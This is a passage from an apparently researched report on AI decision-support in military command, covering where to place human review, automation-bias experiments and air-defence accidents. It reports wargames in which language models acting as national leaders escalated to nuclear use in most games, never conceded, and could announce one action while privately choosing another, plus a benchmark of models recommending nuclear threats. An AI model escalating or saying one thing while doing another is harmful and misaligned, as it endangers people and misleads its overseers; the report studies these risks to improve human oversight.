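Reviewing the last cut takes much more work than reviewing the first, however, because the last leaves 37 discarded plans to inspect and the first leaves only 9 discarded concepts. Suppose a reviewer reads discarded items at random and always recognises the best one. To halve the loss, the reviewer would have to read half the discarded items, which is four or five at the first cut and 18 or 19 at the last. A reviewer with time for only three items would raise the overall chance to 75.6 per cent at the first cut, but only to 73.6 per cent at the last.

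The assumption that the reviewer recognises the best item favours review at the first cut, because a brief concept is harder to judge than a plan with departure times and fuel stops. On the other hand, a mistake at the last cut usually does less harm. The lost plan may differ from a surviving one only by leaving an hour earlier, while a mistake at the first cut may remove the only route that the enemy is not watching. The calculation counts both as the loss of the best plan, so a designer should also ask how much worse the best surviving plan is.

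### Correlated errors and wrong objectives

The cuts are unlikely to be independent, because the stages often use the same data. In the extreme case, the software misjudges the same plans at all three stages. The best plan then reaches the screen 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent with independent cuts, because all the errors fall on the same tenth of operations. But checking a single cut no longer helps. Suppose the map wrongly marks the lake as too shallow for ferries. If an officer restores the ferry concept after the first cut, the software drops the ferry schemes at the second for the same reason. The officer has to correct the map or instruct the software to carry the ferry plan through to the end.

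A reviewer can share the software's errors. An officer who consults the same map as the software will agree that the ferries cannot cross, so the review will not catch the mistake. It is therefore more important for a reviewer to have a separate source of information, such as a scout's report on the lake, than to be senior.

A reviewer cannot tell from the scores alone that the objective is wrong. Suppose the town has medicine for two days, but the software scores plans by how few trucks they lose. A slow, safe plan that arrives on the third day gets the highest score and passes every round of selection. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to know why the column is going and ask when it will arrive.

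Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, explains why such mistakes can be hard to see even afterwards. An analyst can check whether a vehicle that the software called a tank really was one. A plan can't be checked this way, because one that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have been based on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, also argues that staffs using conventional methods are better at changing how a force pursues its goals than at asking whether the goals are right.

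The 90 per cent figure has the same problem, because nobody can directly observe how often the best plan survives in real operations. An evaluator can estimate this in exercises where experts have ranked the options beforehand, but the figure here is an assumption, useful for comparing places to put a check.

### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, describes the loss of options before a commander sees them. He contrasts this with the familiar form of automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows only one target, so the commander can approve or refuse it but cannot compare it with alternatives.

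The two mistakes need different remedies. Training an officer to doubt the software can help when the other targets are on the screen, but it helps much less when they are not, because the officer still has to find them elsewhere.

Talbert's example of the first mistake is the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. Its crews trusted automated threat classifications and gave too little weight to human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

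His example of a disappearing option comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. Software was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a role-player from the opposing team. The role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's pictures below more confident matches elsewhere. Later, another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The recovery depended on the second sensor and on the footage having been kept. If a planning system keeps no record of the concepts it drops, an officer with a similar suspicion cannot go back and check them.

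An enemy can also cause such omissions deliberately. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces, and the deceived side lost about half its strength. He acknowledges that the details are limited.

The boundary between the triage trap and automation bias is less sharp than Talbert suggests. A staff that ignores drone pictures on the next screen makes an error of omission, which is a form of automation bias. If the system never passed the pictures on, the staff is in Talbert's triage trap. Systems that provide the alternatives but put them three menus down, where nobody looks during an attack, fall between the two.

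There is also little evidence on how common the trap is, though the existing accounts make it plausible. Talbert relies on one exercise and on press reports about the Israeli system Lavender, which he describes as contested. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) state that early systems for surveillance and reconnaissance have already narrowed people's options before review, but they do not name any of these systems.

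Talbert's main remedy is to specify what the software must present. Doctrine could require competing explanations, alternative targets or a statement of uncertainty, even if that is somewhat slower. For the relief column, the screen might have to list the dropped concepts with a reason for each.

### When the error starts at the top

A mistake at the strategic level has the widest effect, because every level below takes its goals from the strategic decision. Little public evidence exists about software that advises at that level, but researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders.

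Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two invented nuclear powers through a series of crises. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, with 329 turns in all. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
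3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. Occasionally it replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

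At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only once by deliberate choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

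GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

The earlier example of the occupied province illustrates the danger for a layered system. Suppose ceasefire talks start on Friday, and strategic software with access to this date recommends an ultimatum backed by air strikes. The operational headquarters receives the goal "be ready to strike the supply depots by Thursday", and its software finds good ways to do so. The brigade commander then sees three competent plans for Thursday, none of which is to wait. Officers at both lower levels could approve sound answers to the question they received. Someone at the strategic level could have discovered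 the date's effect by running the same question without it and comparing the recommendations.

Payne did not test a chain of this kind. The models acted as leaders rather than advisers, and no headquarters beneath them turned their decisions into plans. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that took the more extreme action. Some of the aggression may therefore be a reasonable response to the scoring, which would make it an example of a wrong objective. Payne adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that the games had no human players for comparison and were all in English.

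A second experiment comes closer to testing advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose from a fixed list, and the researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. Nearly all of the 23 per cent recommended threats rather than use.

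These figures are much lower than Payne's, but they are rates per answer, while his are rates per game. A game had about 16 turns, with two players choosing at each, so even a small chance of nuclear use per choice would add up. Jensen and colleagues also used no scoring rule that rewarded escalation.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for oversight is that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A staff that asks once may get a recommendation that a second run would have changed, and every lower level would then plan from it. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising and, for some models, on added sentences about a threat to the nation's survival. Jensen and colleagues note that different advice for different countries may be justified, but they could not judge this with their method. They also repeated some questions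 with "None of the above" as an added option. A headquarters could give its officers the same choice whenever software presents a set of options.

### Five places to put human review

A designer can place review before, during or after the narrowing. The table compares five arrangements, which can be combined.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at every level | An officer's attention and a delay at each level | Faults in the surviving options, before the next level builds on them | Officers see only the survivors, or approve out of habit |
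| Limits set in advance | Careful work before the operation | Breaches that somebody foresaw, such as crossing a border | An unforeseen case arises, or the rule does not cover a lost radio link |
| Review of exceptions only | Work to choose the triggers; little time afterwards | Cases that cross a threshold or that the software marks as uncertain | The software is confidently wrong and raises no alarm |
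| Inspection of a sample of discarded options | Records of what the software dropped, and time to read them | Repeated mistakes in scoring | The best option is outside the sample, or the software never generated it |
| A staff plan made before the machine's is seen | Up to several hours of staff work | Options the software never generated, and some wrong objectives | The staff uses the same faulty data, or drops its own plan on seeing the machine's |

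**Approval at every level** by three officers leaves the best plan's chances at 73 per cent unless they also examine the options the software dropped. Each officer may also assume that someone else has already looked. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He proposes that whoever authorises a strike must first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria, and that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. In a layered system, the officer at each cut could write one sentence on why the best of the dropped options was worse than those that remain.

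**Limits set in advance** work well for rules that never change during an operation, such as a ban on entering a neighbouring state. They can also keep the options varied, such as by requiring the software to keep at least one concept that avoids the coast road. They work less well in situations that nobody planned for.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander has to send a badly wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle carries out the mission by itself, so it is more than an advisory system, but its orders show how limits work. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with partial cover. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above a set level, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent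 to the journey time. Dust on the track slows it, adding 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues and sends a short report. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander's approval arrives when it is already partway along.

The story ends well, but the limit did not stop anything. The order contained no instruction for a lost connection, so the vehicle went ahead. It is also unclear whether several small delays, each under 5 per cent, should be added together when applying the limit. Anyone who writes such a limit needs to settle both points beforehand.

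**Review of exceptions** saves the most time because people look only at cases that meet a trigger. Annett and Giordano recommend compulsory human checks at defined escalation thresholds. Another possible trigger is disagreement between repeated runs of the same model. On the figures from Jensen and colleagues, an officer would have to review 57 per cent of escalation questions if only those with five matching answers out of five were exempt, and 33 per cent if four matching answers were enough. But five matching answers can all be wrong, and the software in Talbert's hotel exercise raised no alarm when it lost its target.

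**Sampling discarded options** is unlikely to improve the plan for today's operation unless there are very few to choose from, such as nine concepts. It is better at finding recurring faults. Suppose an officer reads three randomly chosen discards after each of 20 operations, or 60 in total. A scoring fault that affects one discard in 20 would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at least once, assuming its effects are spread evenly, though the officer would still have to recognise it. Sampling cannot uncover options that the software never wrote down, which is a particular problem with a language model that drafts one plan directly.

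**A staff plan made first** can fill that gap, because the officers start from the mission rather than from the machine's list. A full plan takes hours, as in the CADET trial. A quicker version is for the staff to write down broad concepts, perhaps in half an hour, before anyone looks at the software's twelve concepts. If the staff's list includes a lake crossing and the software's does not, somebody can ask why. Another reason to keep the two lists separate until both are finished is that people and a machine did worse in the laboratory experiment when they generated options together.

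Talbert suggests hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement. This is easier to introduce, but the judgement is less independent because the analyst has already seen the recommendation.

For the relief column, it would make sense to spend most of the review time on the first cut. The staff could write their own concepts, compare them with the software's, and read all nine that the software proposes to drop. Fixed limits would apply throughout, and for most of the detailed timetables the staff would need to review only the exceptions. They could check samples between operations. The balance would change in missile defence, where Talbert accepts that seconds matter and some checks must give way. He would keep the delays for decisions with irreversible consequences.

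### Approval gates or command through intent

Authors disagree about how much a commander should delegate once such a system is running. One group wants compulsory approval gates, points that a recommendation cannot pass without a person's consent. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. They set four conditions for real human authority:

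- Authorised people can reject or change an output without bringing the work to a halt.
- They can see which model, data and rules produced it.
- Ambiguous or high-stakes cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- No output can trigger a consequential action by itself.

Wei and Shu's main concern is dependence on commercial suppliers. Their paper responds to a dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. A supplier's update or usage policy can change what a model will analyse, and so remove options without anyone in the chain of command deciding to. Wei and Shu therefore want the armed forces to control which version is in use and to be able to return to an earlier one. Supplier changes are another possible source of loss that none of the five arrangements is certain to reveal, although comparing results before and after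 an update might.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) applies gates to a design for the Brazilian armed forces. Several AI programs would gather evidence and propose options, and a person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons before it took effect. The programs' permissions depend on the level of command. At the strategic level, they may produce analyses and scenarios, but generals and the defence ministry make the decisions. At the operational level, they may propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, they may only issue alerts and suggestions.

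People who approve recommendations just before they have practical effects can still miss that options were discarded earlier. A strategic analysis that leaves out negotiation has no direct practical effect, yet it determines what the operational software will be asked to plan. Braga and colleagues call for compulsory approval points at each level but leave their exact position to be defined. Those points should include the moment when a level discards options. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposed design.

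Hepworth and colleagues start from the opposite position. They argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase long used in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that a person can watch a machine closely and intervene in time. But an enemy will try to jam the connection this requires, and waiting for a person can waste the speed that the force acquired the machine for. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which the commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the result. Responsibility would rest on the training, testing and rules of the whole unit as well as on the person giving the order.

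This is mission command with a machine as the subordinate, though Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of its usual principles, does not apply to machines, and that machines can handle a commander's intent only in some circumstances. A human driver told to "save the soldier, but avoid detection" would draw on a lifetime of experience when the two aims conflicted. A machine needs some version of that judgement in its objective, and if the objective is wrong, the machine can stay within every limit without raising an alarm. The casualty story also makes delegation look easier than it is, because the unapproved detour turns out to be right, and approval would have arrived just as late if the detour had led into an ambush.

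The two positions are closer for advisory software than for driverless vehicles. People can usually still talk to one another during planning, so the case against continuous control is weaker at that stage. Even in the casualty story, the commander compares three routes and approves one before the vehicle leaves. A force could require approval when it narrows the plans, then delegate execution. The hard cases are plans that have to change after contact is lost. For these, the commander needs to decide in advance whether the people or machines on the spot may choose a new option, must return to an earlier one, or should stop.

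### Shared data and the pull towards the top

Review points affect who holds authority in a headquarters as well as which mistakes people find. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes the risk that senior leaders with a detailed shared picture of the battlefield will be tempted to manage every tactical action themselves. It quotes the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative. On this view, a general who can see a brigade's bridge on a screen may start choosing where the brigade crosses, even though the officers there know more about the river.

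The same article also argues that AI can have the opposite effect. Software that runs on a small unit's own equipment could give junior leaders better analysis without making them wait for headquarters, and would keep working when the enemy jams communications. The Prussian army, after all, developed mission command partly because nineteenth-century battles had become too large and too fast for one person to direct. The article predicts that commanders will move between central and local control as an operation develops, and argues that an army's habits and training will influence which of the two AI pushes it toward. It does not measure the effect.

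Depending on how review is arranged, decisions could stay with lower levels or move up to their superiors. If the reporting limit in the casualty story had been 1 per cent instead of 5, even the slowdown for dust would have needed the commander's attention. Many such limits would gradually turn delegated decisions into requests for permission. Giving every headquarters live access to the options that lower levels discard could have a similar effect, because a superior could dispute the brigade's choice of crossing before the brigade had finished making it. Instead, the officers responsible for the decision can see the records of discarded options at the time, and a superior can inspect them after the operation.

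Information about discarded options is also useful when it passes from higher to lower levels. Suppose the operational headquarters sends the brigade its objective, the purpose, and a short list of rejected alternatives, including a lake crossing rejected because the water was too shallow for ferries. A brigade engineer who measured the lake that morning and found it deep enough can then correct headquarters.

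## When people accept or override machine advice

Researchers can rarely tell from real operations whether a commander was right to accept or reject a recommendation, so they set tasks with known answers and deliberately give some wrong advice. Most of these tasks are much simpler than planning a campaign, and few of the participants have been serving officers.

### Nine countries and one curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries in 2022: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The task worked as follows:

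1. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by a few features, such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and heard after each one whether they were right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
3. A supposed team member then gave its own identification. It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and its description said either that it had gone through extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood.
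4. Participants kept their answer or switched to the other one.

The researchers randomly varied the source, description and correctness of the advice. Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 25 per cent for people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices distrust the machine, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

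The evidence for the curve is weaker than the sample size suggests. The differences are small, and the statistical model explained very little of the variation in who switched. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also measured people's background rather than assigning it, so experts may differ from novices in other ways that make them cautious.

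Besides, people use the advice well when they switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the switches by those with the most.

Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of the algorithm's identifications, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. The best performers also paid more attention to how the algorithm was described, switching about 20 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was not. This is a reason to choose reviewers who can still do the work without the software.

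### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited the 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

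Kahn and colleagues looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, and only when the advice came from the algorithm. Cadets switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (one person's answer in one round), and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers counted failures to follow right advice as algorithm aversion, and the rates were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but just as averse to algorithms, and that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

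The finding on automation bias stands up to a closer look at the numbers. The findings on aversion do not.

### What the percentages count

When there are only two possible answers, the first answer and the advice can combine in four ways:

| First answer | Advice | If the person switches | If the person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Abandons an agreed right answer | Agrees with the advice |
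| Right | Wrong | Automation bias | Correct override |
| Wrong | Right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Corrects a shared mistake | Shares the mistake |

Automation bias of this kind can appear only when the person's own answer is right and the advice is wrong, and aversion only when the reverse is true.

The percentages that Kahn and colleagues published appear to be shares of all the easy trials with advice from the algorithm, although the researchers write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of advice from the algorithm, one would expect about 524 easy trials with that advice, and the researchers report 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and they report 1,592. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first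 answer in only about half of those trials, so the reported totals are too large to cover only contradictions.

The table recalculates them on the assumption that exactly half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched on wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials, as published | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | About 8% | About 18% |
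| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials, as published | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with right advice | About 89% | About 90% |

A separate statistical model in the paper, which uses only trials with wrong advice, supports the corrected figures for automation bias. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians', but it is based on about 20 mistakes and could plausibly be between 4 and 12 per cent. Both rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some people had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had no right answer to give up.

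The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define following the advice as switching to match it. A cadet whose first answer was correct had no reason to switch when the advice was also correct, and so seems to have been counted as rejecting it. The reported 89 per cent rejection rate for correct advice is hard to explain otherwise. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly. If their first answers in the test were as good, correct advice would have agreed with them in about 199 of 258 trials. It would have contradicted them in only the other 59, yet the researchers count 229 rejections.

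The civilians had scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing. On the same assumption, right advice contradicted their first answer in about 382 trials. Subtracting the switches leaves about 30 real rejections out of 59 for the cadets (roughly 50 per cent) and 304 out of 382 for the civilians (roughly 80 per cent). These estimates are very rough, because the practice pictures were easier than the test and the cadets' rate would change a lot if the advice was not wrong exactly half the time. But they show that there could be a large difference in the cadets' favour even though the two published figures are nearly equal. The experiment is not good evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, or that aversion is the more common of the two errors.

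A headquarters that records only whether its officers changed their minds will have the same problem, so it also needs to record what they thought before they saw the recommendation.

### Why the cadets did better

The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, and West Point teaches all its cadets to work with it. The experiment did not test whether this training explains the cadets' results, because it compared two groups without varying anyone's training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the training in its headline. In the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, but AI background and practice score did not. The model also does not support the nine-country curve, although it was based on far fewer people.

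Other differences could have contributed. The civilians came from nine countries and did the task three years earlier, before chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets expected to make such decisions in their careers and may have tried harder. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues find this encouraging and take it as a sign that the cadets matched their trust to the quality of the source. However, advice from the "well-tested" source was wrong just as often, because its correctness was random. The cadets responded sensibly to a worthless description. Officers could respond the same way to a supplier's assurances about a planning system, so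 somebody has to check that the assurances are true.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives overall switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians in one place, but 14 and 23 per cent in another. In both pairs, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so the comparison is more reliable than either set of rates.

### What senior officers say they trust

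Cadets are years away from working in a large headquarters. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) questioned officers much closer to that work, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US forces draw their future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can measure each feature's effect separately. In October 2023 the officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

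Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which averaged 0.47 when the technology put the most civilians at risk. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems that shared control with a person (0.68) more than fully autonomous systems (0.59) or manually operated ones. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

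Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The results show that senior officers have considered views about AI, but no participant received a recommendation or had to decide whether to follow one. Stated attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour, as they were for the pilots who obeyed a false engine warning.

The officers were also told the number of civilians killed and the contribution to the mission, which a real commander learns only after the decision. A commander choosing among three routes for a relief column cannot base trust in the software on how the journey turned out. Lushenko's subject is strategic decision-making, but the officers rated a technology in use by an army at war. He expects their attitudes to carry over between levels of command, though he leaves this for others to test.

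### Labels that made no measurable difference

Two rounds of Australian experiments in 2024 tested what people do with machine advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, recruited 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software puts on objects, and the labels could be right or wrong. The participants had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot a person with a weapon and to spare a person with a camera or phone.

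The first 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

Some participants needed the help, because the camera had an unusual shape and many people mistook it for a weapon. When the video was clear, the label was wrong and the person wore military clothing, the researchers' model gave a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if the object was a rifle and a 32 per cent chance if it was the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions in that set of clips.

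Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also report that participants hesitated to fire. With clear video, they say, people decided correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the model's results for the rifle and the camera. Half of the clips should have shown weapons, so the figures also imply an overall accuracy of 82.5 per cent, which doesn't match the overall figure of 77.6. They fit very well, however, if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9 per cent the share of shots that were correct. On that reading, participants shot about 97 per cent of the people with weapons and about 41 per cent of the people without them. They were therefore too ready to fire, and training based on the published interpretation would encourage them to fire even more readily.

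In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the participants may have given the labels no weight. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar device. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They remained confident in their own judgement even when it was wrong.

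Such labels may still influence some people, because a round with only 27 participants could have missed even a fairly large effect. In one set of blurred clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. That difference was not statistically significant, and its direction is odd, but it shows how imprecise the estimates are. Participants in the blurred round were also more likely to say that the labels had affected them.

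The labels in this experiment were apparently wrong half the time, as was the advice at West Point. It is appropriate to ignore advice of that quality. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use a more realistic system that is right about 80 per cent of the time.

### Why people check accurate software less

An army would not knowingly buy planning software that was wrong half the time. Automation research that predates current systems suggests that people behave differently with an aid that is usually right than with one that is wrong that often.

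Much of that research came from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. Later writers cite a 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick for the distinction between omission and commission. In 2004 Mary Cummings applied the idea of automation bias to decision aids for time-critical tasks. Dobos and colleagues also draw on her later work on "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible for a harmful decision because a machine contributed to it. People who feel less responsible have less reason to look for mistakes.

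Automation can also reduce discussion within a team. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists that suggested decisions and others had paper ones. When the automated suggestions were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists were more likely to make the wrong choice. They also talked less before deciding, when more discussion might have exposed the mistake. Military planning staffs rely on the same kind of discussion to catch errors.

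The most important finding for a modern system is that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported this in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote. A likely reason is that checking seems pointless when it almost never finds an error.

A headquarters with more automation bias can still make fewer bad decisions. Suppose one headquarters uses a program that gives 10 wrong recommendations in 100, and the staff, who have learned to be careful, catch 7 of them, so 3 get through. A second headquarters has a better program that gives only 2 wrong recommendations in 100, but its staff have stopped checking, so both get through. The second headquarters is in danger when conditions change. If the enemy learns to deceive its program and the error rate rises to 10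 in 100, all 10 mistakes get through, and the staff may not notice the change.

The West Point and Australian results may underestimate automation bias in practice, because their participants had little chance to get used to a reliable aid.

### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Two air-defence disasters are often cited as examples of opposite errors. In both, a crew had very little time to combine automated information with its own judgement, though neither involved a planning system.

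During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a Royal Air Force Tornado, in separate incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error by the automated aid started a chain of mistakes by people and machines, and the established practice of favouring automated settings made the problem worse.

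In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

A general instruction to be more sceptical of automation might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crews would have done better to question their system. It could not have helped the airliner, because the Vincennes crew should have believed theirs. Officers need to know when their system tends to fail, and they need a second source of information that they can check quickly.

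The labels "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" explain only part of what happened. If an army's standard practice is to leave a system on its automated settings, a crew that does so is following its training, and retraining individual operators will not remove the cause. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from an organisation's orders to trust a system too much. Their short account of the Vincennes does not establish whether the crew noticed the correct identification and dismissed it, or misread their displays under stress. A crew that dismisses correct information may need to learn how reliable the system is, while a crew that misreads it may need a clearer display.

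### From short tasks to a command staff

The experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes ignore correct advice, at rates that differ between groups. These rates are poor predictors of what a command staff would do.

The people studied differ from those who would use these systems in command. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Experienced officers may spot a bad plan that a cadet would miss, or they may be so used to a system that they no longer check its plans. Lushenko's officers had the right experience, but his experiment did not measure their behaviour. Israeli experiments on explanations involved 2,015 military personnel, so larger military samples are possible.

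**The answers are harder to check.** The West Point error rates cover only rounds in which a participant could see the right answer, and exclude harder rounds in which an important feature was completely hidden. A brigade commander judging an enemy's intentions usually has important information hidden too. In the nine-country experiment, people switched slightly more often when the task was harder, so they may depend on the machine most when they are least able to check it. That experiment's harder rounds seem to have combined less visibility with less time, and only experiments that vary the time limit alone can separate the two effects.

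**Participants in the aircraft task had to commit to an identification before they saw the advice.** The screen then reminded them of their answer before they made a final choice. This resembles, on a small scale, the safeguard of having a staff write its own plan before looking at the machine's. An officer who opens a planning program and immediately sees three recommended routes has not committed to an answer, so automation bias could well be more common there than in the experiments.

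**Staffs work in groups and under strain.** Each participant decided alone, within seconds, and nobody's life depended on the result. A staff may spend hours on a plan, and one member can correct another's mistake, unless the software discourages discussion, as the electronic checklists did. Hay writes that nobody yet knows how much automation bias there is in Army units under the stress of combat. He wants the Army to study it in its most realistic exercises, with tired soldiers and poor communications, and to compare ways of displaying the advice.

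**The aircraft task tested only errors of commission, not the errors of omission that matter most in a layered system.** Kahn and colleagues note that they could not observe omissions because participants could correct an answer only when advice arrived. The aircraft was also always on the screen, and "friendly" and "enemy" were the only possible answers. An officer who would have rejected every false identification at West Point could still approve one of three sound plans without noticing that a better one was missing.

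## What an explanation should show, and whether it improves decisions

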